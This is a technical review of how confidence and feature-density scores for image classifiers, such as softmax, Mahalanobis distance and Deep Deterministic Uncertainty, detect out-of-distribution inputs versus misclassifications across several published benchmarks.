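A network's classification accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. On NINCO, Janiak and colleagues found that networks more than 10 points apart in accuracy often detected new classes about equally well. With Relative Mahalanobis, some networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k but not fine-tuned on ImageNet matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts.

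The averages also combine new classes that resemble ImageNet's, as in NINCO, with more distant images such as textures. Near classes are usually harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty detected house numbers better than CIFAR-100 images, which are much more like the training data. Softmax confidence also does worse on near classes. On the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, its false-positive rate was 56% for ImageNet-OOD, compared with 48% for textures and 45% for iNaturalist.

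Some of the progress on near classes may come from training on them. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks using softmax confidence and found that the best networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher OOD AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, but almost the same ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, so those networks had already trained on its supposedly new classes. SSB-Hard, one of the five datasets used for the transformer results, also comes from ImageNet-21k, so part of the benefit of the larger labelled set may have the same explanation.

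## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Being unfamiliar and being wrong are different properties, and an input can have either one without the other. The digit network gives an example of each combination:

| | The network is right | The network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | an ordinary 4, read as a 4 | a 4 with a closed top, read as a 9 |
| Unfamiliar input | a blurred 3, read as a 3 | a letter from another alphabet, read as a 7 |

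A good density score gives high confidence to both images in the first row and low confidence to both in the second. It correctly ranks the ordinary 4 above the letter, but it wrongly ranks the misread 4 above the blurred 3, which the network classified correctly.

Familiar inputs can be misclassified even when they aren't ambiguous. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested networks on retinal scans in four categories. Scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training set but a quarter of the test set. One network recognised only 12% of them. Adjusting the outputs for the new class frequencies raised the average recognition rate across all the networks from 14% to 53%, which means that many of these errors came from the low share of drusen scans in the training set. There is no reason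 to expect a score based on distance to the nearest class to flag such scans, because the training set contained others like them.

### What a perfect shift detector is worth

Take five ordinary inputs and five shifted ones, and a score that is 1 for every ordinary input and 0 for every shifted one. Its OOD AUROC is 1. Suppose the network makes one error in each group. The eight right predictions and two wrong ones form 16 pairs:

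- In four pairs, the right prediction is on an ordinary input and the wrong one on a shifted input, so the score ranks them correctly.
- In four pairs it is the other way round, so the score ranks them incorrectly.
- In the other eight pairs, both inputs are from the same group and tie, which counts as half.

The failure AUROC is therefore (4 + 4)/16 = 0.5, no better than guessing.

Now suppose the network makes no errors on the ordinary inputs and two on the shifted ones. The score ranks ten of the 16 pairs correctly and ties on the other six, so the failure AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Each input's score is the same as before, and only the location of the errors has changed.

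For a score like this one, which only separates the two groups, the general formula is

$$\text{failure AUROC}=\frac{a+b}{2},$$

where $a$ is the share of right predictions that are on ordinary inputs and $b$ is the share of wrong predictions that are on shifted inputs. The fourth premise requires both shares to be high.

The next table applies the formula to a network that misclassifies 5% of ordinary inputs.

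| Error rate on shifted inputs | Failure AUROC if half the inputs are shifted | Failure AUROC if 1% are shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 |

A perfect shift detector helps find errors only if the network errs much more often on shifted inputs. Even then, it misses most errors if shifted inputs are rare, because most errors then occur on ordinary inputs. A real density score also ranks inputs within the shifted and ordinary groups, so it can find errors better or worse than a perfect shift detector.

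### A benchmark of failure detection

Jaeger and colleagues make three criticisms of how researchers evaluate confidence scores, one of which is that several fields work on the same problem but use different metrics and rarely compare their methods. The choice of metric can change which method ranks higher. For example, ConfidNet adds a network that predicts the probability the classifier gives to the true class. On CIFAR-100 its failure AUROC was 0.889, against 0.875 for softmax confidence averaged over 50 runs with units randomly switched off. But the network used for averaging was more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%) and had a better AURC (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better).

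Another objection is that most studies test only ordinary images or only new classes. Few include the covariate shifts in between, such as images from a new hospital or of an unseen breed, although these can also cause errors.

Their remaining criticism is of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection itself. Many papers on it aim to catch a classifier's mistakes, according to their stated goals, but measure how well a score separates two datasets. That measurement rewards a score for accepting an in-distribution image even if the classifier gets it wrong. It also requires deciding which images count as OOD, and people can reasonably disagree about a slightly blurred photograph.

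Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, in which they compare all scores by AURC. For new-class shift, they first remove the in-distribution images that the network misclassified, so that the result reflects how well the score detects the new classes. On one dataset, removing these images moved a score based on the largest logit from fourth place to ninth by failure AUROC.

The benchmark uses six training datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, animal photographs from camera traps (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON-17), and ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes (BREEDS). The shifts include 15 kinds of image corruption, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes, either from another dataset or left out of training. Jaeger and colleagues tested 12 scores on convolutional networks and nine on a pre-trained vision transformer.

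None of the methods from the literature beat softmax confidence across all the tests. Softmax confidence, plain or averaged over runs with random units switched off, was best or close to best on ordinary images and under covariate shift. OOD detection methods had an advantage only on new classes.

The study included just one feature-density score, the Mahalanobis distance, and tested it only on the vision transformer. The table gives its failure AUROC for some of the tests.

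| Training data | Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.949 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | corrupted | 0.928 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-10 | new classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | unseen subclasses | 0.818 | 0.576 |
| BREEDS | ordinary | 0.943 | 0.852 |
| BREEDS | unseen subclasses | 0.782 | 0.634 |
| iWildCam | ordinary | 0.865 | 0.677 |
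| iWildCam | new classes | 0.861 | 0.713 |
| SVHN | ordinary | 0.902 | 0.864 |
| SVHN | unseen digits | 0.938 | 0.973 |

The Mahalanobis score had the worst AURC of the nine scores on ordinary images from five of the six datasets, but it ranked first or second in eight of the 11 tests on new classes. According to the study's text, SVHN was the only dataset where it was best on new classes similar to the known ones, but in the tables it also ranks first on the two tests that pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

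On unseen subclasses of CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis had an AURC of 0.158, against 0.070 for softmax. Averaged over all coverage levels, the predictions accepted using Mahalanobis contained more than twice as many errors, even though the classifier was equally accurate in both cases.

The design of the tests explains part of this pattern. The new-class tests mix ordinary images with images from new classes, so a score that separates the two does better. Detecting the shift doesn't help in the unseen-subclass tests, because they contain only shifted images. On BREEDS, the transformer misclassified 2.1% of ordinary images and 24.1% of images from unseen subclasses. In an equal mixture of the two, a perfect shift detector would have a failure AUROC of about 0.74. That is higher than the 0.634 Mahalanobis achieved on the unseen subclasses alone, but lower than the 0.782 softmax achieved on the same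 images.

The poor results on iWildCam may be due more to the features than to the density score. It was the only dataset where the transformer had a worse AURC than the convolutional network, and Jaeger and colleagues suggest that features learned from ImageNet may not suit camera-trap images. They didn't test nearest-neighbour distances, normalizing flows or Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, so another density score might still do better.

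Jaeger and colleagues found that the usual 32-bit arithmetic puts softmax at a disadvantage. When the largest logit exceeds the others by about 17 or more, the softmax output rounds to exactly 1, so all the images above that point get the same score. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the transformer's outputs and lowered the failure AUROC of softmax from 0.949 to 0.859, which would have made the Mahalanobis score, at 0.904, appear better. They used 64-bit arithmetic to avoid this, and any comparison of density with softmax on a very confident network needs a similar precaution.

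### Errors on medical images

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) studied only errors on in-distribution images, reasoning that most inputs in a clinic should be in-distribution. They compared nine scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. None consistently beat softmax confidence. The result was the same for the scores they retested on two other network architectures.

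Two of the nine scores, the trust score and DUQ, use distances in feature space, but neither is a plain density. The trust score did well on some datasets but did significantly worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes were less clearly separated in feature space. On breast ultrasound, the DUQ network was only 56% accurate, compared with 74% for the ordinary network, so its result there is weak evidence about whether distance works as a confidence score.

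Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk-coverage curves, because a more accurate classifier can have a better curve even if its confidence score is no better at ranking errors. They use failure AUROC instead and, where possible, test all the scores on the same classifier. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is better for choosing a whole system, while failure AUROC is better for studying a score on its own. The choice of metric matters less for density models fitted after training, because they leave the classifier's predictions unchanged.

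*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) measured OOD detection and failure detection on the same images. Its networks were trained on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations. The OOD images were 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 scans with annotations. The possible diagnoses were the same for the training and OOD images, so this is covariate shift.

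| Data and network | OOD AUROC, softmax | OOD AUROC, Mahalanobis | Failure AUROC, softmax | Failure AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet-18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Ultrasound, VGG-16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

The Mahalanobis score was much better at detecting the rulers and annotations, but softmax was better at detecting errors in all four cases. On ultrasound, the Mahalanobis score detected errors barely better than chance. When Anthony and Kamnitsas used it to reject predictions, accuracy on the remaining images sometimes fell.

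They computed this score from an early layer, which is good at detecting artefacts such as rulers but may be less informative about the diagnosis. They report that failure detection was also comparatively poor with other layers, but don't give the figures. The test sets were small, with only about 55 ordinary ultrasound scans. Still, the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic for a perfect shift detector if the artefacts have little effect on how often the network errs.

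### A partial replication from 2026

Kalita and Singh repeated part of this work on four image datasets, including the retinal scans. They mainly study a consistency score, which measures whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, softmax confidence had an average failure AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for consistency. On vision transformers the figures were 0.891 and 0.855. They also cite a 2026 benchmark of medical image classifiers under distribution shift, in which no score was best across settings.

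This confirms that softmax confidence is hard to beat at finding errors on ordinary images. It is weaker evidence about density, because the main comparison was with a different kind of score. One method did beat plain softmax confidence. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image raised the failure AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939.

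In one experiment, the same 14 networks were nearly always wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Kalita and Singh attacked the images with small changes designed to make the network wrong, then measured how well each score separated attacked images from clean ones. The attack strength is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack strength | Softmax AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
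|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.723 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.875 |

The attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class, so softmax confidence is higher for most attacked images than for clean ones. The Mahalanobis score detects attacked images better as the attack gets stronger. On four of the networks, a similar attack changed at least 98% of predictions at strengths 4 and 8, so detecting attacked images was almost the same as detecting errors. This attack wasn't designed to evade the Mahalanobis score, so the result doesn't show that the score would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

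### Why flag unfamiliar inputs at all

Under new-class shift, the network misclassifies every unfamiliar input, so using OOD detection to find errors needs no further justification. Jaeger and colleagues accept this, and their benchmark counts every image from a new class as a failure.

Under covariate shift, flagging unfamiliar inputs can waste a lot of effort. Suppose a clinic's network classifies 1,000 scans, 100 of them from a new scanner. It misclassifies 5% of the scans from the old scanner and 8% of those from the new one, making 53 errors in all. A doctor who reviews every scan from the new scanner catches eight errors, but also reviews 92 scans that the network classified correctly. Reviewing 100 scans at random would catch about five errors. If the 100 unfamiliar scans instead showed a disease that wasn't one of the network's classes, reviewing them would catch 100 of 145 errors.

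A clinic with a new scanner doesn't know the model's error rate on the new scans until someone checks the labels, and the rate could be 8% or 50%. A low feature density is a sign that the clinic's earlier accuracy figures may not apply, even if the first few predictions are right. A doctor might then review a sample of the new scans before deciding whether to keep using the model. Failure AUROC doesn't measure how useful a score is for prompting this review.

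A prediction can also be right for a bad reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas replaced the ruler or annotation in a copy of each OOD image with nearby parts of the same image, then checked whether the diagnosis changed. Some predictions were right only when the artefact was present. These made up a larger share of the OOD predictions with high softmax confidence than of all OOD predictions. A score gets a higher failure AUROC for accepting such predictions, though the network could get similar images wrong if the artefacts stopped coinciding with the right diagnosis.

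Some users want to find unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to the current prediction. A researcher may be looking for images to add to the training set, and an engineer may want to know when a camera has gone out of focus. In anomaly detection there may be no classifier, and Jaeger and colleagues exempt such cases from their criticism. For these purposes, OOD AUROC is the right measure if the test includes the kinds of unfamiliar input the user cares about.

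Feature density isn't always the best way to detect unfamiliar inputs. On the 14 networks that Kalita and Singh attacked, the Mahalanobis score detected house numbers about as well as softmax, with an OOD AUROC of 0.889 against 0.890. It did worse on CIFAR-100 images, at 0.801 against 0.853.

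## How well density tracks errors as the data shift

Covariate shift varies in severity. Slightly blurring a photograph rarely changes a classifier's answer, but heavy blurring often does. As the blur increases and accuracy falls, a useful confidence score should fall too. Among equally blurred images, it should also be lower for those the network misclassifies.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested softmax probabilities under increasing shift by distorting CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Dividing the logits by a temperature chosen on undistorted images gave well-calibrated probabilities on ordinary test images, but the calibration error rose significantly under strong distortion.

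Ensembles of ten networks had the lowest calibration error when the shift was large, and five networks were enough to get most of that benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't produce a similar improvement, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't come simply from their size.

Ovadia and colleagues left out methods that model the density of the data because those methods' assumptions differ too much for a fair comparison. They also focused on calibration rather than on ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones.

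### Corrupted photographs

Postels and colleagues extended this kind of test to density scores. They call what they measured "calibration", but most of their methods don't output probabilities, so their main metric is the failure AUROC.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain the standard test images corrupted in 15 ways, each at five strengths. For each kind of corruption, they pooled the clean images with the corrupted images at all five strengths and computed one AUROC. The table shows the average over the 15 kinds and five training runs.

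| Method | What the score uses | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | class probabilities | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| Average with random units switched off | class probabilities | 0.866 | 0.818 |
| Ensemble | class probabilities | 0.850 | 0.824 |
| SNGP | class probabilities and distance | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| DUQ | distance to class centroids | 0.773 | did not converge |
| Contrastive training | feature density | 0.794 | 0.750 |
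| Reconstruction | feature density | 0.790 | 0.726 |
| Posterior Network | feature density | 0.784 | 0.743 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) | feature density | 0.673 | 0.635 |

On CIFAR-10-C, three of the four density methods beat softmax entropy by at most 0.012, and the fourth, DDU, was far behind it. On CIFAR-100-C, all four did worse than softmax entropy. None came close to the ensemble or to averaging predictions made with random units switched off.

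The small lead on CIFAR-10-C depends on the metric. On the ranking metric that Postels and colleagues also used for rotated digits, softmax entropy scored 0.708, contrastive training 0.706, reconstruction 0.697 and the Posterior Network 0.676.

Each method used its own network, so the methods were ranking different errors. The contrastive network classified 94.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the ordinary network 88.2%. On CIFAR-100, the Posterior Network was 52% accurate and the ordinary network 61%. Small gaps in the table are therefore weak evidence about the scores themselves, but the gap of more than 0.1 between DDU and softmax needs another explanation, since their networks were about equally accurate.

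### Detecting corruption and finding errors

In their own 2021 paper, Mukhoti and colleagues tested how well DDU separates clean CIFAR-10 images from the same corrupted images at each strength, using four network architectures. They reported that DDU's density separated the two groups better than softmax entropy or SNGP did, and often matched an ensemble. But they measured this separation by OOD AUROC, which doesn't depend on whether the network classified the images correctly.

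Both results can be true. Suppose a score depends only on the strength of the corruption, and the network's error rate rises in steps of ten points, from 10% on clean images to 60% at the fifth strength. The score separates clean images from corrupted ones perfectly, so its OOD AUROC is 1. Now pool equal numbers of images from all six levels and compare each right prediction with each wrong one:

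- In 64% of the pairs, the wrong prediction is on the more corrupted image, so the score ranks the pair correctly.
- In 21% of the pairs, the right prediction is on the more corrupted image, so the score ranks the pair incorrectly.
- In the remaining 15%, the two images are equally corrupted and tie.

The failure AUROC is about 0.71, and it would be lower if the error rate rose less steeply.

Softmax entropy had a failure AUROC of 0.782 on the real images. To do that well in the example, a score needs to separate correct from incorrect predictions among equally corrupted images, where recognising the corruption doesn't help.

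Postels and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each kind of corruption, which favors density in one respect. If a harmless change in brightness lowers the density more than a harmful blur does, the score doesn't fall, because the test never compares brightened images with blurred ones, although a camera in use would produce both.

With CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the same study reports an OOD AUROC of 0.978 for the contrastive method and 0.741 for the ensemble. The ensemble was better at finding errors on CIFAR-100-C, with 0.824 against 0.750 for the contrastive method. This reversal doesn't depend on comparing two groups' versions of DDU.

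### Street scenes and changing light

Postels and colleagues then tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road, building or sky. Each pixel counts as a separate prediction. For one test set, they applied the same 15 corruptions to Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs.

The other dataset consists of scenes generated in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the training scenes, the sun was directly overhead. In the test scenes, the sun was lowered step by step to five degrees below the horizon, and the rain was increased in four steps. These changes are closer to what a car meets on the road than added noise, although the images are still synthetic.

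| Method | Corrupted Cityscapes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Average with random units switched off | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Reconstruction, feature density | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.731 | 0.467 |

The density scores did much worse than softmax in both tests. On simulated driving, DDU was worse than guessing, giving a wrongly labelled pixel a higher density than a correctly labelled one slightly more than half the time. SNGP scored 0.853 in this test and softmax scored 0.854, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beats softmax.

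In the paper's example images from the darkest scenes, with the sun below the horizon, every network shown labelled most of the sky as building, an error that density ought to detect. The softmax network was the most confident in this mistake, and the network trained with reconstruction was less confident.

Softmax still ranked errors better over the whole dataset, probably because many errors lie along the edges of objects, where softmax confidence is low. The border between a road and a pavement is ambiguous, but every training scene contains such borders, so there is no reason for the density to be low there. Reporting errors at edges separately would test this explanation, but the study doesn't do so.

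### Why the density scores did badly

Postels and colleagues argue that a density score ignores the predicted probabilities. An input's position in feature space gives some information about whether the prediction is right, but the features also vary in ways unrelated to correctness.

The comparison between SNGP and DDU supports this. Both use spectral normalisation, but SNGP's score, which comes from its class probabilities, did far better. The comparison isn't controlled, because the researchers trained the two networks with different optimisers and settings. Comparing density with softmax entropy on DDU's own network would be cleaner, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

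DDU uses feature density to detect unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy to detect ambiguous ones. Blur and noise make an image both less familiar and harder to recognise, so a test on these images would be fairer to DDU if it used both measures instead of density alone.

Extra information in the features can't be the whole problem, though. Training with reconstruction keeps more of that information, yet the resulting density ranked errors much better than DDU's on CIFAR-10-C. On rotated digits, stronger reconstruction was associated with better error ranking.

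Another reason, given in an appendix to the same paper, is that a density model describes features under one fixed set of network weights and doesn't account for uncertainty about those weights. This could explain why ensembles do better, but not why a single softmax network does, because its weights are fixed too.

Poor covariance estimates are another possible cause. According to the appendix, the researchers fitted DDU's Gaussians for CIFAR-10 to 64 batches of images. If these had the training batch size of 128, the fit used 8,192 images, or about 820 to estimate each class's covariance matrix over 100 features. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, the smallest estimated variance would then be about 0.42, and squared distance along that direction would count more than twice as much as it should.

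Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how much such choices matter for finding the errors of ImageNet classifiers. After they removed the 512 directions in which the features varied most, the remaining features were close to Gaussian for two vision transformers but had much heavier tails for a Swin transformer and for convolutional networks. Giving each class its own covariance matrix, as DDU does, worked worse than a shared matrix on the heavy-tailed networks, but a shared matrix missed real differences between classes on the near-Gaussian ones. Distances to nearest neighbours were close to the best option on all the networks.

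A badly fitting covariance is therefore a real problem, but probably not the main one. On one of the vision transformers, changing the distance measure altered the failure AUROC by 0.015 on average. Measuring distance from the training examples of the predicted class, instead of from all of them, altered it by 0.056. This fits the argument that a score has to take the prediction into account. DDU's original density sums the densities of all the classes, so it is the same whichever label the network returns.

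The choice of layer also matters, at least for detecting shift, because early layers respond strongly to noise and texture. Mukhoti and colleagues use the output of the last convolutional layer, and neither group reports how error ranking on corrupted CIFAR images varies by layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas tried other layers on medical images but found none that detected errors well.

Finally, the DDU networks in this comparison may have been poor, since they were also much worse at detecting house numbers than the original version. That could explain much of DDU's deficit, but not why the other density methods, which detected house numbers well, still didn't clearly beat softmax at finding errors.

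### Which results other groups have repeated

The FD-Shifts benchmark independently supports the result on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, since the Mahalanobis distance also ranked errors less accurately than softmax did there. But the size of DDU's deficit and the result below 0.5 on simulated driving both rest on one group's implementation.

Part of the gap exists before any shift. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it only on clean images. Softmax confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for the distance to the predicted class's mean. The study is small, with one training run and a crude distance that ignores correlations between features, but it agrees with the larger benchmarks, in which softmax was already ahead on ordinary images.

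The broadest recent comparison is *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025). It tested 22 scores on four image datasets, using the convolutional network VGG-13 and a fine-tuned vision transformer. VGG-13 was trained in three ways, which were ordinary training, training to estimate its own confidence, and training to abstain. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores in each setting rather than averaging results, and used statistical tests to find the top group of scores that they couldn't distinguish from the best one.

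For errors on ordinary images, scores based on class probabilities dominated the top groups on both architectures. This matches the finding of Jaeger and colleagues and extends it to more scores, but it isn't fully independent evidence because the two studies share a protocol and some datasets.

The shifts in this comparison are new classes, not corruptions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the new datasets into near, middle and far groups according to their distance from the training data in the features of a CLIP network. The best scores changed with distance:

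| Images to flag | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary images | class probabilities | class probabilities |
| Near new classes | size of the logits | mixed |
| Middle distance | angle to class means, distance to decision boundaries, size of the logits | error in reconstructing the features |
| Far new classes | angle to class means, distance to decision boundaries, nearest neighbours | parts of the features outside the main directions of the training data, among others |

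The information in feature space became more useful as the inputs became less familiar, but the Mahalanobis distance was seldom the best way to use it. Dividing features by their length improved the distance in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the transformer comparisons, yet the improved version rarely reached a top group. Removing the low-variance directions also helped on VGG-13, but not enough to bring the distance into a top group. On ImageNet, however, the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance was the single best score in 34% of the comparisons, more often than any other, while the plain version was best in 6%.

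The ranking of scores also depended on how far the training features had collapsed towards their class means. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of this collapse to predict a shortlist of scores for a network, without any out-of-distribution images. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, where the best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest fixed score did. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predictor did no better than a random shortlist of the same length.

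### Natural shifts

Natural shifts are less uniform than artificial corruptions, which apply the same operation to every image. Shin and Kim tested ImageNet classifiers on three collections with natural shifts: ImageNet-A, photographs selected because they fool classifiers; ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions; and ObjectNet, household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places. In all three, the correct label is still one of the known classes.

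In the reported experiments, feature-distance scores alone, including the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, were consistently worse than softmax confidence at finding errors. The distances helped only when added to softmax confidence, and the gain was largest on the natural shifts.

The choice of reference group mattered more on these images than on artificial corruptions. Adding distance from all the training images worked well enough under synthetic noise and blur. On ImageNet-A, it helped less than adding distance from the predicted class's images, and on one transformer it made the ranking worse. An oil painting of a dog, for example, may be far from the training photographs as a whole but not far from what the network has learned about dogs.

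There is less evidence on natural shifts than on corruptions. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests on unseen subclasses, the Mahalanobis distance also did much worse than softmax, but the result about the reference group comes only from Shin and Kim. ImageNet-A favours methods that add to softmax, because its compilers chose images on which a classifier's outputs were misleading.

### Brain recordings

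In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) moved from images to electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained classifiers on two hospital datasets. In one, recordings were labelled normal or abnormal; in the other, by degree of dementia. They then altered the test recordings to mimic mistakes that could happen in a clinic, such as plugging electrodes into the wrong channels or using the wrong filter.

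The table gives the OOD AUROC on the first dataset for some of the strongest alterations. The last column is for a separate generative model, which learned the distribution of the recordings rather than that of the classifier's features.

| Alteration | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.775 | 0.942 |
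| Different reference electrode | 0.517 | 0.851 | 0.998 |
| Slow activity filtered out | 0.446 | 0.285 | 0.872 |
| Fast activity filtered out | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.990 |

On this dataset, the Mahalanobis distance was the best of the five classifier-based scores for the first three alterations. On the dementia dataset, it was again clearly best for shuffled channels and changed references, but another score was slightly better for the wrong sampling rate at the two higher strengths. The generative model was better than the Mahalanobis distance throughout.

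Filtering out slow activity moved the recordings closer to the training data, as measured by the Mahalanobis score, and stronger filters had a larger effect. As the cutoff rose from 2 to 8 hertz, the AUROC fell from 0.348 to 0.285 on the first dataset and from 0.263 to 0.153 on the second. The cause may be the one Müller and Hein found for blank images. Slow waves carry much of an EEG's power, so removing them may weaken the activations and leave short feature vectors that lie close to every class mean. Bomatter and Gouk didn't test this, but dividing each feature vector by its length would be a simple check.

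These figures measure detection of altered recordings, not of wrong diagnoses. For the wrong sampling rate, the study also reports the classifier's accuracy, which was 80.5% on unaltered recordings and 67.5% on an equal mixture of unaltered and altered ones. The classifier was therefore right on only about 54.5% of the altered recordings, in a task with two possible answers. Still, a score that perfectly separated altered from unaltered recordings but ranked them at random within each group would have a failure AUROC of only about 0.65, because nearly a third of the errors were on unaltered recordings.

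## Combining density with class probability to decide what to trust

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty doesn't rely on density alone. Mukhoti and colleagues combine density with softmax entropy in a two-step rule:

1. If the feature density is low, distrust the prediction, whatever the softmax outputs are.
2. If the density is high, look at the softmax entropy. Low entropy means the input is clear, and high entropy means it is ambiguous.

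Each step needs a threshold. Suppose the digit network withholds its label when the log density is below −300 or the entropy is above 0.5. The table applies these thresholds to three inputs with made-up scores.

| Input | Log density | Softmax entropy | Density alone | Entropy alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 4 | −250 | 0.08 | accept | accept | accept |
| A 4 that might be a 9 | −260 | 0.69 | accept | withhold | withhold |
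| A shoe, labelled "2" with 99% confidence | −900 | 0.08 | withhold | accept | withhold |

Mukhoti and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a network on Dirty-MNIST and tested it with pictures of clothing. Density separated clothing from digits but did not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing ranged from low to high.

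Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one network labels the shoe "2" with 99% confidence and another, trained on the same data, labels it "7" with 99% confidence. The average of their outputs is close to an even split, just as it would be if both networks gave "4" and "9" about equal probability. But each network's own output for the shoe has low entropy. They prove more generally that if an ensemble is equally uncertain about two inputs overall but its members disagree more about one of them, at least one member has lower entropy for that one.

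The rule still makes two kinds of mistake. It accepts the wrong label when the network confidently classifies a legible 7 as a 2, because the feature density is high and the entropy is low. It also withholds the correct label for a blurred 3 if blurring has lowered the density enough.

Two thresholds don't rank predictions from most to least trustworthy, which a risk-coverage curve requires. One way to get a ranking is to estimate the probability that the label is right. Let $p$ be the softmax confidence and $u$ the probability that the input belongs to no known class. Then

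$$P(\text{right})=(1-u)\,p.$$

This is close to 0.99 for the ordinary 4, 0.5 for the ambiguous one and 0 for the shoe. But estimating $u$ again requires assumptions about the new classes. Under covariate shift, the network may still label an unfamiliar input correctly, so low density should reduce confidence by less than the formula implies. Several methods therefore use the network's observed mistakes to learn how much weight to give density.

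### Learning from the network's mistakes

Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, train a second network to predict whether the classifier is right:

1. Store the last-layer features of all the training images.
2. For each training image, find its ten nearest neighbours, leaving out the image itself.
3. Give the second network the neighbours' features, whether each neighbour's label matches the classifier's prediction, and the softmax confidence.
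4. Train it to output the probability that the prediction is right.

The mistakes come from the training images, so the classifier must misclassify some of them. The method needs no out-of-distribution images. Ramalho and Miranda tested it on an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the failure AUROC on the standard validation images, a newer validation set called ImageNet-V2, and corrupted images.

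| Score | Standard | ImageNet-V2 | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (better of two versions) | 0.848 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Average distance to neighbours | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.826 |
| Neighbours that share the predicted label | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.844 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.842 |
| Second network | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.862 |

On their own, the distances did worse than softmax, but combining them with softmax helped slightly. On the standard images, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors rose from 0.590 to 0.600. For detecting ImageNet categories absent from training, the second network had an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.835 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.821 for softmax.

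It's not clear how much of the improvement comes from density. The neighbours' labels predicted errors better than their distances did, and the second network uses both. It also receives the neighbours' features, so it could learn that the classifier often errs in a particular region even if that region is full of training data.

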